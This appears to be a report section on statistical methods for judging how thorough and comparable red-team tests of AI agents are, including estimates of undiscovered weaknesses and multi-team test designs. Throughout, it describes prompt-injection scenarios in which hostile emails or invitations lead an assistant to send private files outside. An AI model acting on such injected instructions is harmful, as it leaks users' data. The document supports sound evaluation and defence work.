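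A developer that pays for two teams usually wants them to find as many different weaknesses as possible, so it gives them different jobs. It also wants to fix a serious weakness at once rather than wait for a second team to finish. Both choices are sensible ways to make one product safer, but they remove most of the evidence about how reliable the teams are.

UK AISI says that it and CAISI both work with Anthropic and OpenAI on finding vulnerabilities, so a matched test is possible. A developer could give each institute a frozen copy of the same agent for two weeks, with identical access, and keep the two sets of findings separate until both had finished. Meanwhile, the developer could fix any serious flaw in the public version without changing the copies.

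Developers could also publish more from the tests they already run. OpenAI withholds the details of prompt injection attacks to avoid helping future attackers, but it could still publish the number of weaknesses that more than one team reported. Customers could use that number and the dates of OpenAI's fixes to get some idea of whether the teams kept finding the same weaknesses or each found new ones.

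## How to estimate what the testing missed

If a developer published how many weaknesses two red teams both found, a customer could also estimate how many neither team found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wildlife. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

### Two teams with some findings in common

Suppose team A finds 12 weaknesses in the email assistant, team B finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. (These numbers are invented.) Team B found 4 of team A's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the weaknesses, its 10 findings are a third of the total:

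estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

Together the teams know of 18 different weaknesses, so about 12 remain undiscovered. This figure is rough because the overlap is so small. By luck, the teams could easily have shared three findings instead of four, which would raise the estimated total to 40, or five, which would lower it to 24.

The calculation also depends on four conditions, all of which red teams can easily break. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, which describes software for counting hard-to-reach groups of people, lists them: the population must stay the same, nobody may lose or misread a mark, the two samples must be independent, and every member must be equally likely to be sampled.

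Some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the assistant has 50 weaknesses, and each of two teams finds 80% of the 10 easy ones and 10% of the 40 hard ones. On average, each team would find 8 + 4 = 12, and the two would share 6.4 + 0.4 = 6.8. The estimate would be 12 × 12 / 6.8, or about 21, because most of the shared findings are easy ones. The estimate was also too low on the university network. Two typical testers had 6.9 findings each and shared about 1.1, which gives an estimate of 42, but Lin and colleagues counted 49 from all ten testers.

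Teams that work in similar ways also produce low estimates. *Correspondence*, a letter on medical statistics, includes an example in which two lists each contain half of a population of 1,000. Independent lists would share about 250 people, but these share 400, so the estimate is only 625. Two red teams that use the same checklist or AI assistant could underestimate in the same way.

The estimate will instead be too high if the developer gives the teams different jobs. If team A concentrates on emails and team B on calendar invitations, they might share only two findings, and the estimate would double to 60 even though the assistant was no weaker. Fixing flaws between the two tests also inflates the estimate.

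*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that two lists alone can't be tested for independence. A third team allows a partial check. Suppose team C finds 12 weaknesses, of which team A found six and team B found six. If A and B worked independently, about three of the 12 would be on both their lists. If five are, either the two teams look in the same places or those five are easy to find. The check doesn't show which, but in both cases the estimate from A and B is probably too low.

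Biologists have compared such estimates with populations whose size they knew fairly well. In *Reliability of Different Mark-Recapture Methods for Population Size Estimation*, nearly every method underestimated the population in the first two survey periods, and most overestimated it in the last. The reference count for the last period was probably incomplete, so some of those high estimates may have been more accurate than they looked. Red teams have no reference count unless someone plants known weaknesses in the agent.

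### When two findings count as the same weakness

A red team misreads a mark when it counts one weakness as two, or treats two different weaknesses as the same. In the first example, if the engineers overlook two of the four matches, the estimate rises from 30 to 60. If they wrongly match two more pairs, it falls to 20.

Two recent papers match failures by the fix that would prevent them, much as Elder and colleagues did for the medical records system. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer can treat a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar criterion in a program called SafeAudit, because two failures that look alike may have different causes. SafeAudit's fixes are short rules in the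 agent's instructions. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that general rules, such as telling the agent to verify all data, didn't work because they didn't address the specific cause.

Two red teams could apply this idea by writing the narrowest fix that stops team A's attack, then running team B's attack against the repaired assistant many times. If B's attack almost never works, the two findings match. The fix has to be narrow, because blocking all outgoing email would make every leak look like the same weakness. The teams should also decide in advance whether the findings match if A's fix stops B's attack but B's fix doesn't stop A's. Requiring each fix to stop the other team's attack would produce fewer matches and a higher estimate of the weaknesses both teams missed.

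### More than two teams

The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimate that works with any number of teams. If M teams test the assistant, f₁ is the number of weaknesses that exactly one team found, and f₂ is the number that exactly two found, then

estimated number missed = ((M − 1) / M) × f₁² / (2 × f₂).

The best guide to how many weaknesses the teams missed is how many appear on only one team's list. If many do, the teams probably missed others, but if nearly all the weaknesses found are on several lists, they probably missed few.

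Suppose five teams find 40 different weaknesses, 18 of them on only one team's list and nine on exactly two. (This example is also invented.) The estimated number missed is 4/5 × 18² / (2 × 9) = 14.4, so the assistant has about 54 weaknesses in all. For the two teams in the first example, f₁ is 14 and f₂ is 4, so the formula gives 12.25 missed weaknesses, almost the same as the earlier estimate.

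The lowest estimate the published counts allow is that the ten professionals missed about 86 vulnerabilities on the university network, in addition to the 49 they found. This estimate is very uncertain. If some vulnerabilities were easier to find than others, the true number would be higher, because Chao's formula then gives something close to a lower limit. But IT staff were patching the network during the study, which would have reduced the overlap between the testers' findings and inflated the estimate.

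*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same formula on a much larger scale to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which one program feeds another automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Each input counts as an animal caught, and each path through the code counts as a species. In one test of an image-reading library, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths after 12 hours, including 447 reached only once and 70 reached twice. The formula put the number of missing paths at about 1,430, so the fuzzer had found an estimated 78% of the total. After 24 hours, the estimate was 98%.

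That second estimate was slightly optimistic, because it implies a total of about 5,200 paths and the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of a week. A tester who stopped after a day would still have been right that most of the paths were known. Researchers are still examining how reliable such estimates are, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to test them.

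Böhme also warns that the estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, five red teams that only send emails can estimate how many email weaknesses they missed, but not how many weaknesses an attacker could reach through a web page.

### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

Rare findings can also help a red team decide when to stop testing. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a hypothetical red team has recorded 200 successful attacks, and 12 weaknesses account for only one success each, the chance that the next success exploits a new weakness is about 12 / 200, or 6%. For the fuzzer after 24 hours, the chance that the next input would reach a new path was 95 in 125 million.

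A red team will naturally check this number as it works and stop once it seems low enough. But a statistical bound that is right 95% of the time for a test of fixed length will be wrong more often if the team keeps checking it and stops on that basis. Li and colleagues developed a bound that remains valid however often the team checks.

The method resembles a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of seeing a new kind of failure in the next session is below 10%. Each session without one multiplies the money by 1.1, and each session with one cuts it to a tenth. If the true chance is 10%, the money stays the same on average, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the true chance is higher, the gambler loses money on average. In both cases, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching $20 is good evidence that the true chance is below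 10%.

The gambler reaches $20 after 32 sessions in a row without a new failure. A test whose length was fixed in advance would need 29, so being free to check at any time adds only three sessions in this simple case. The full method combines bets of many sizes that start at different times, so that the many new failures at the beginning don't ruin the gambler.

Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. At first, the chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure was roughly 15%. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%. Each of those sessions needed a trusted label for whether the agent had failed, which in this experiment came from an AI model. A variant of the method uses a cheaper, less reliable labeller's verdicts for most sessions and checks only a random sample against trusted labels.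 It needed 896 trusted labels on average, but 8,943 sessions.

These numbers depend heavily on the rule for deciding which failures are of the same kind. At most 1,033 sessions contained a failure. An AI model described the failures, and software sorted them into 538 kinds, so many kinds appeared only once. With broader categories, the chance of seeing a new kind would have been lower from the start, and the testing would have ended sooner.

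The sessions also came from ordinary users. An attacker doesn't choose emails at random from those the assistant normally receives, so a low chance of new failures in normal use is weak evidence about what a determined attacker will find. The method doesn't account for how much harm each failure does, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a failure too rare to appear in any feasible sample could still be catastrophic.

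### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get the assistant to leak a file, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994, or about 1%.

If no attempt produced a leak, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the attack success rate, which is 10% for 30 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one leak. Kaur traces this reasoning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

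The 1% bound covers only attacks like those the team tried. If the team sent the same email 300 times, it learned almost nothing about other emails. If it drew 300 emails at random from a published collection, the bound applies to that collection. An attacker who writes a new email for this assistant might succeed most of the time, as CAISI's tests of published and new attacks suggest.

How much a failed attack campaign should reassure a buyer also depends on how well the red team can tell safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives an example of a campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine (0.9 / 0.1). Another campaign would break the unsafe model just as often, but the safe one 85% of the time. If that campaign fails, the odds drop by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15 / 0.1). Even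 five failures in a row of the second campaign would be weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the first.

A team's record of breaking agents is therefore not enough to show how strongly its failure to break an agent suggests that the agent is secure. A team that breaks nearly every agent it tests will rarely fail, and when it does, bad luck may be almost as likely an explanation as a strong agent.

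### Attempts by the same person

The calculation for 300 attempts also treats them as independent, but one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. A skilled attacker succeeds more often than average across all their attempts, and someone with a bad idea may try it 50 times.

Suppose n attempts come from several people who each make m of them. Each attempt counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its variance is v. Let r be the correlation between two attempts by the same person. One person's total number of successes then has the variance

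m × v + m × (m − 1) × r × v = m × v × [1 + (m − 1) × r].

The first term is the variance of m independent attempts, and the second adds the correlation between every pair of them. Different people's attempts are independent, so the variance of the overall success rate is

(v / n) × [1 + (m − 1) × r].

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. The margin of error grows with its square root.

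Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts by 464 people, or about 585 each. If r, the correlation between attempts by the same person, were 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 584 × 0.01 = 6.84, and an interval should be about 2.6 times as wide as one that treats the attempts as independent. This value of r is invented but not extreme. With an average success rate of 3.2%, it would mean that contestants' true success rates typically differed from the average by about 1.8 percentage points. The organisers could calculate the real value from their records.

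Even widening the interval 2.6 times is too little for this competition, because contestants didn't make equal numbers of attempts. In that case, m in the formula is the sum of the squares of each person's number of attempts, divided by the total number of attempts, which gives the most active people much more weight. With 50 people averaging about 4,800 attempts and the rest averaging about 80, m is at least 4,200. The design effect is then about 43, and the interval should be at least 6.5 times as wide as the usual formula gives. The overall success rate would be 3.2% plus or minus about 0.4 percentage points, rather than less than 0.1. The 271,588 attempts would carry as much information as about 6,300 independent ones.

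The same correction weakens a result with no successes. If three people each made 100 of the 300 failed attempts, and r is again 0.01, the design effect is 1.99. The attempts are then equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 2%. This is approximate because a team with no successes can't estimate r from its own results.

Attempts can also resemble each other because they target the same scenario. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same kind of correlation to measure how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task. A red team that makes 1,000 attempts in two scenarios may therefore have too few scenarios as well as too few people.

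### How many teams a comparison needs

Estimating an agent's attack success rate usually requires more teams than finding out which agent is hardest to attack. The comparison is enough for a company choosing between agents, but a regulator who wants every agent to stay below a 5% attack success rate needs to know the actual rate.

When several red teams test the same agents, their success rates vary for three main reasons besides chance. Some agents are weaker than others (agent variance). Some teams get higher rates against every agent, because they are more skilled or count successes more generously (team variance). Some teams do unusually well against particular agents, perhaps because they have attacked similar ones before (team-by-agent variance).

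A generous team that adds ten percentage points to every agent's rate doesn't change the ranking, so team variance drops out of the comparison. It does change each agent's level. If T teams each test every agent, and make so many attempts that chance hardly matters, then

reliability of the ranking = agent / (agent + team-by-agent / T)

reliability of the level = agent / (agent + (team + team-by-agent) / T),

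where each word stands for that variance. A reliability of 1 would mean that a new set of teams would get the same results.

These formulas are adapted from *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well tests of ability rank AI models. The paper studied the software that surrounds a model, but the algebra is the same with red teams in place of software. Suppose the agent variance is 100, the team variance 150 and the team-by-agent variance 50. These invented values correspond to typical differences of 10, 12 and 7 percentage points.

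| Reliability wanted | Teams needed to rank the agents | Teams needed to state their levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 18 |

Rankings lose this advantage if a different team tests each agent, because variance between teams then affects the comparison too. A reliable ranking then needs as many teams as a reliable estimate of the level. This is usually the case when a buyer compares reports that two developers commissioned separately.

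More attempts can't make up for too few teams. With the same invented variances, a ranking by one team has a reliability of at most 100 / 150, or 0.67, no matter how many attempts the team makes. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in real data from nine sets of tasks, covering 54 models and 13 surrounding programs. An unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. In one set of web-browsing tasks, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

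The estimates are rough because most of the sets used only two surrounding programs. For the web-browsing tasks, the estimated agreement between two programs on the ranking was 0.151, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577. Similarly, a study with two or three red teams could show that teams differ, but it would give only a rough idea of how much they differ and therefore how many teams the next study needs.

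Reliability can also be high when errors are large. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers tests scored by a language model, gives a formula for the smallest difference between two systems that a test can detect. With the invented variances, that difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 50 / T) percentage points, where T is the number of teams. This is about 14 points for two teams and about 9 for five. Two teams would be enough for a ranking reliability of 0.8, but they often couldn't tell which of two agents ranked next to each other was safer.

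Reliability also depends on which agents are being compared. If a buyer narrows the comparison to the best three, the variance between agents shrinks, while the disagreement between teams may stay the same. The buyer then needs more teams to choose among those three than to narrow the field in the first place.

Each team also has to test each agent more than once, because a single run can't separate a real team-by-agent difference from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs for this reason.

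### Measuring how much the testing covered

None of these methods can estimate weaknesses on a route that no team tried. A red-team report therefore also needs to state how much of the agent the testing covered, which can be measured in several ways.

| What to count | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|
| The share of planned scenarios that the team attacked | Scenarios that nobody planned, and how hard the team tried in each |
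| The share of pairs of an input channel and a tool | The attack's wording, and harm that takes several tools |
| The number of known attack strategies that the team tried | New strategies, and how skilfully the team used the known ones |
| The share of risk categories with at least one test | Differences between weaknesses in the same category |
| New weaknesses found as attempts increase (a discovery curve) | Weaknesses that the team's methods can't reach |

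Counting input channels and tools separately can make testing look more thorough than it was. Suppose the assistant reads emails, calendar invitations, attachments and web pages, and has five tools that could do harm. A team tries to trigger all five tools through emails, but only one tool through each of the other channels. It has covered every channel and every tool, but only 8 of the 20 channel-tool pairs. It hasn't checked, for example, whether a calendar invitation could make the assistant delete files.

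Covering all 20 pairs leaves fewer attempts for each. If the team divides 300 attempts equally, each pair gets 15, and if all 15 fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate for that pair is 18%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, recommends broad coverage with enough trials in each combination, but the number of trials needed grows quickly. Testing each pair with 27 attack strategies would create 540 combinations, more than the team's 300 attempts.

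Recent tools for testing agents report some of these measures. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming program that reached 60 of the 61 tools through which its test agents read outside material. For tools that change something, such as making a payment, it reached 25 of 27 in AgentDojo but only 27 of 63 in AgentDyn, a more complex test environment. The paper treats these figures as measuring how exposed an agent's tools are. But the program could also have missed the other 36 tools in AgentDyn because it wasn't a good enough attacker.

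*AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of an agent's tools that the tests used, so using three tools out of ten gives 30% coverage. The paper notes that one trivial use counts as much as many varied ones, so high coverage doesn't mean the tools were tested thoroughly. It separately measures other aspects of testing, such as the paths the agent took and the range of inputs it received.

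Comparisons of coverage also have to account for effort, because a method can look broader simply by doing more testing. *X-AgentRed* (2026) measures how many tools an agent has used after a given number of test runs, including unsuccessful ones. It warns that equal numbers of runs don't mean equal effort, since one of the methods it compares repeats its search many times.

Counts of attack strategies depend on how someone draws up the list. Dziemian and colleagues condensed their 27 strategies from a list of nearly 1,000. A team that tried 20 strategies could claim to have covered 74% of the short list, or about 2% of the long one. Both lists include only strategies that contestants used.

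One test covers only part of a risk category. A team that tricks an assistant into forwarding one file has tested for data leaks, but the assistant may leak data in many other ways. SafeAudit measures this kind of gap. It takes an existing set of safety tests and writes rules that would prevent the failures those tests reveal. It then adds the rules to an agent's instructions and generates new situations in which the agent might do harm. Across three sets of tests and 12 environments, more than 20% of the new cases were still unsafe.

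That figure is good evidence that an agent can pass the original tests and still be unsafe, but it is a less exact measure of what the tests missed. The main comparison used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, which may have ignored some rules that did cover the situation. The cases also involved ordinary or ambiguous requests instead of attacks. SafeAudit doesn't claim to have found every gap, because the number of possible unsafe situations is unlimited. It reports a curve that was still rising as the number of cases grew.

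A discovery curve that flattens is more reassuring, but it may only mean that the team has run out of ideas. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's fuzzing tests, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's code, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer learns from its earlier inputs and had reached a new part of the program. Human attackers also build on what works, so a red team's curve could stay flat for a week and then rise sharply when someone first tries an attack through a calendar invitation.

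## Test rules that would make results comparable

Suppose a company has to choose between three email assistants and can hire six red teams. If each team tests only one assistant, a high attack success rate could mean a weak assistant or a strong team. The company can separate the two by having every team test every assistant under the same rules.

### What the organisers fix

The organisers freeze a copy of each assistant, including its model, standing instructions, filters, tools and permissions, and reset it after every attempt. They also build simulated mailboxes and tools that always behave the same way. For the joint tests on fraud and leaks, Seah and colleagues wrote such tools by hand because some of the original datasets used a language model to imitate the tools, and its output varied.

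Every team plays the same attacker, a stranger who can send emails and calendar invitations, knows which tools the assistant has, and sees only the replies they receive. An attack succeeds if a file on an agreed list of private files reaches an outside address, whether or not the assistant tells the user. A rule applied to the outgoing mail determines whether a listed file was sent.

Each team has 40 hours per assistant and a maximum number of attempts. Practice emails count as attempts. The time limit prevents a team from spending a month refining each email, and the limit on attempts prevents a team with an automated attacker from sending thousands of emails an hour.

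Every team spends half of its time on a common part, writing its own attacks for the same 12 scenarios and making 20 attempts at each. Teams spend the other half on free search, looking for any weakness that this attacker could exploit, with up to 500 attempts.

### Who tests what

Teams get better with practice, so the order in which they test the assistants matters. Three assistants can be tested in six orders, and the organisers draw lots to give each of the six teams a different one. Each assistant then comes first for two teams, second for two and last for two. The teams don't talk to each other, and the developers see no findings until everyone has finished.

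If no team has time to test all three assistants, the organisers can plan for the teams to have one in common. Suppose one team's attacks succeed 30% of the time against A and 20% against B, while another team's succeed 15% of the time against B and 10% against C. Adding the gap each team found (10 points between A and B, and 5 between B and C) puts A and C 15 points apart. This is a fairer estimate than the 20 points from comparing 30% with 10% directly, because the second team also had less success than the first against B.

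If each of the six teams tests two of the three assistants instead of all three, the work falls from 18 tests to 12. But comparing two assistants indirectly, through their results against the third, combines the errors of both comparisons. Under simple assumptions, the result is only as precise as if three teams had tested all three assistants, which takes only nine tests. Having each team test two assistants therefore makes sense mainly when teams are short of time, or when the organisers want more people in the free search.

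In February 2026 NIST published a report on statistical models that can estimate several sources of variation at once. NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In a test with several red teams, the same kind of statistical model could estimate how much the results depend on the team, the assistant and the scenario.

### Planted flaws and blind judges

Before the free search, the organisers plant eight known flaws in each assistant, such as a missing permission check on one tool. They leave these flaws out of the common part so that the flaws can't affect the success rate. Afterwards they rerun each successful attack with the planted flaws removed. If an attack stops working, it depended on one of those flaws.

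The share of planted flaws that a team finds is a direct but rough measure of its detection rate. If a team finds five of the eight, its true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 91%. The organisers can also plant only flaws they have thought of, and these may be easier to find than the assistant's real flaws.

The organisers then pool the findings, standardise their format and remove the teams' names. Two judges separately decide which findings are duplicates, how severe each one is and, where the rule can't settle it, whether the attack succeeded. The organisers show each judge some recorded runs twice to check that judge's consistency, and include some runs without an attack to measure false alarms. Hiding the assistant's name also helps, unless the judges can recognise its style.

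Finally, the organisers rerun every successful attack 20 times, along with a random sample of failed ones, to find out which results were luck.

### What the report should state

The table lists what a reader needs to compare one report with another, filled in for assistant B.

| Item | Entry for assistant B |
|---|---|
| Version and set-up | Build of 2 November 2026 with its normal filters; reads email, calendar and files; can email anyone; no memory between attempts |
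| Attacker | A stranger who can send emails and invitations, knows the tools and sees only replies |
| Budget per team | 40 hours; 20 attempts in each of 12 scenarios, then up to 500 in free search |
| Success | A listed private file reaches an outside address |
| Teams | Six, in random order; one had tested an earlier version; all used AI tools to write attacks |
| Common part | 72 successes in 1,440 attempts (5.0%); at least one success in 25 of the 72 combinations of team and scenario (35%) |
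| Successes by team | 2, 5, 8, 12, 18 and 27, each out of 240 attempts |
| Free search | 2,310 attempts; 14 real weaknesses, of which eight had one finder and three had two |
| Planted flaws | Eight; each team found between two and six, and the teams together found seven |
| Judges | Agreed with each other on 188 of 200 runs, and with themselves on 38 of 40 repeats |
| Faults | The mail server failed during 26 attempts, which the teams repeated |
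| Records | Team, time, scenario, route, kind of attack and result for every attempt, including failures; attack texts withheld |

The individual teams' results matter as much as the 5.0%. Suppose the same six teams, listed in the same order, had 6, 9, 10, 19, 25 and 39 successes against assistant C, or 7.5% overall. The teams differ far more than the assistants do, but all six had more success against C than against B. If B and C were equally secure, the chance of all six teams having more success against the same assistant would be 1 in 32.

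If the company had instead compared one team's report on B with another team's report on C, it would often have been misled. B would have looked like the weaker assistant in 12 of the 30 ways to assign two different teams to the two reports.

The free search gives two estimates of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. The teams found seven of the eight planted flaws. If they also found seven-eighths of the real weaknesses, there are 16 in total and two remain. Chao's formula gives a total of about 23, which leaves about nine. The first estimate may be lower because the planted flaws were too easy to find, but with only eight of them, the difference could be due to chance. A cautious company would assume that at least nine weaknesses remain.

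The records should include failed attempts because they show where the teams looked. If only 12 of the 2,310 free-search attempts used calendar invitations, a reader will know that the report contains little evidence about that route.

### What existing guidance asks for

Banks in the European Union already face binding rules on red teaming. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, regulators choose important financial firms that must undergo a threat-led penetration test, usually every three years. Testers imitate attackers who are likely to target the firm. If they get stuck, the people managing the test can give them information or access, so two banks' results may reflect different amounts of help. To avoid repeat tests, a regulator confirms that the test met the requirements, and regulators in other EU countries can accept that confirmation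 instead of asking for a new test.

The most specific guide for AI agents is a voluntary one from 2025 by OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body. An online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists 12 categories of threat, each with its own tests, such as poisoning an agent's memory or getting round human approval. The guide does not include metrics that are comparable across environments and leaves them for future work.

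| Element of the design | EU bank rules | CSA and OWASP guide |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Required, at least three | Recommended |
| Frozen copy | No, testers attack live systems | Recommends an isolated environment |
| Budget | At least 12 weeks of active testing, with no set number of attempts | Omitted |
| Several teams on one target | Omitted | Omitted |
| Planted flaws | Omitted | Omitted |
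| Judges who don't know the team | Omitted | Omitted |
| Severity | Part of the findings | Recommended for setting priorities |
| Failed attempts | No count required | Recommends reporting successes as a share of attempts |

Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a companion study to the guide, examines PyRIT, a free Microsoft program that automates attacks. It proposes checking whether different testers who use the same attack templates get the same coverage. It also notes that PyRIT tests a model's replies and doesn't itself run an agent's tools. Two teams that relied on PyRIT could therefore agree that an assistant had refused to send a file without checking whether the file had been sent.

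International standards are less advanced. ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two global standards bodies, plans a specification, TS 42119-7, on red teaming for all types of AI system. It will cover definitions, planning, methods and reporting of findings. The project entered the work programme in April 2025, and *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still lists the document as planned, so it imposes no requirements yet. In a more general part of the same series, published in November 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) tells testers to choose their methods according to the system's risks. ISO/IEC's draft of another part, on text-based systems, includes red teaming and builds on the unfinished specification.

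One European standard is already stricter about requiring tests, though not about how to run them. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, ETSI EN 304 223 requires security testing before an AI system's release and encourages developers to use independent testers. HackerOne sells such testing, so it would benefit from a broad reading of the standard.

NIST has several relevant documents, but most are drafts and none sets out a full multi-team test:

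- *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This would help two teams describe their threat models in the same words. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026. A bulletin from NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agents and expects it to inform later guides on assessing security. It refers to "SI" because US agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".
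- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft on running fixed, automatically scored tests. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, researchers at Princeton urged NIST to make reliability an explicit aim of such tests, alongside accuracy.
- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for building custom evaluations. Comments closed on 6 October 2026.

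NIST's newest draft, open for comment until February 2027, is about how much AI helps people do things they couldn't do before, not about red teaming. Guidance on agents may follow, since a January notice in the Federal Register (2026) requested evidence on their security and suggested that the answers could inform technical guidelines and assessment methods.

The institutes that ran the joint exercises have also published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It recommends that testers check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and that they record every change they make to a test and its effect. However, it explicitly excludes red teaming and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

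Organisers could therefore take scenarios from the CSA guide, terms from NIST and minimum testing times from the bank rules. They would have to add the repeat teams, planted flaws and blind judging themselves.

### Whether common rules make testing worse

Common rules could make red teams worse at finding surprises, which is often why companies hire them. In the competition that CAISI summarised, one contestant wrote a family of attacks that worked in 21 scenarios. If the organisers had given everyone the same attacks to send, the results would have been easier to compare, but nobody would have found that family. Rules can also lead testers to focus on harms that are easy to count. The international network warns that automatic scoring carries this risk.

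Developers can also prepare for a test they know, for example by training an assistant on the 12 common scenarios. NIST seems to share some of the doubts about uniform tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the TEVV-Athlon method lets organisations design their own evaluations instead of using uniform ones. This is sensible for a company with unusual needs, but two companies that each design their own test will struggle to compare results.

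Dividing each team's time between common scenarios and free search answers much of this objection. The international network distinguishes how testers score a model's output from how they obtain it. Testers who compare models should always score them the same way, but they may need different prompts to find out what each model can do. For red teams, this means using one definition of success while letting each team write its own attacks, even for the common scenarios.

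A team that spends only 20 of its 40 hours on free search will find fewer weaknesses than it would in all 40, though probably more than half as many, because the easy ones tend to come first. A company that only wants to fix its own assistant, not compare it with others, would do better to spend all 40 hours on free search.

Preparation is harder to prevent, but organisers can look for signs of it. They could publish six of the 12 scenarios and keep six of similar difficulty secret. If attacks on assistant B succeed 2% of the time in the published scenarios and 15% in the secret ones, while A and C show no such gap, B's developer has probably trained it on the published ones. After each round, the organisers can retire some secret scenarios and replace them with new ones based on weaknesses found in the free search. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*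 describes a similar approach to ordinary ability tests, a voluntary NIST programme launched in 2026 that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results, because the programme starts with few datasets and tasks.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

The full design takes 720 hours of testing, with six teams each spending 40 hours on each of three assistants. Lin and colleagues paid professionals $2,000 for at least ten hours' work. At $200 an hour, the testing alone would cost $144,000, and the organisers would still have to pay the judges and build the frozen copies. Few companies would spend this much to choose an email assistant, but a regulator or a group of large customers might share the cost.

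AI attackers could cost much less. At the hourly price of the ARTEMIS runs with GPT-5, 720 hours would cost about $13,000. But six copies of one AI attacker wouldn't replace six teams, because the copies would tend to miss the same things. A mix of two or three human teams and several different AI attackers seems a better use of a limited budget.

Readers can compare two reports without seeing the working attacks or every scenario, as long as they know the rules, the budget, the definition of success and the counts. Organisers can therefore keep the attacks and scenarios secret, since publishing a working attack could help thieves and publishing every scenario would help developers prepare for the test. A government institute could hold the full records, match the teams' findings and publish only the numbers. EU bank regulators already do part of this: they receive a summary of the findings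 and confirm that the test took place, without publishing the weaknesses.

The US government has gone further and withheld the rules as well. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August the White House disclosed neither its framework for evaluating advanced models nor the metrics. The government released 132 pages of records in September after a freedom of information request, but Marcus (2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Without the full rules, outsiders can't tell whether two results are comparable, even if the testing is excellent.

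Testing quickly enough may be the hardest problem. If six teams take two months and the developer updates the assistant every month, the report will describe a version that has already been replaced. The banks' three-year cycle would be far too slow.

The organisers can repeat the parts that take less work more often. When a new version of assistant B comes out, they can automatically resend the saved attacks from the common part to both the old and new versions. The developer may have blocked only those particular attacks, so two teams could also spend a few days writing new ones for both versions. If the new attacks succeed equally often against both, the update has probably done little to stop a determined attacker, and the company should assume that the new version may still have the weaknesses described in the old report.
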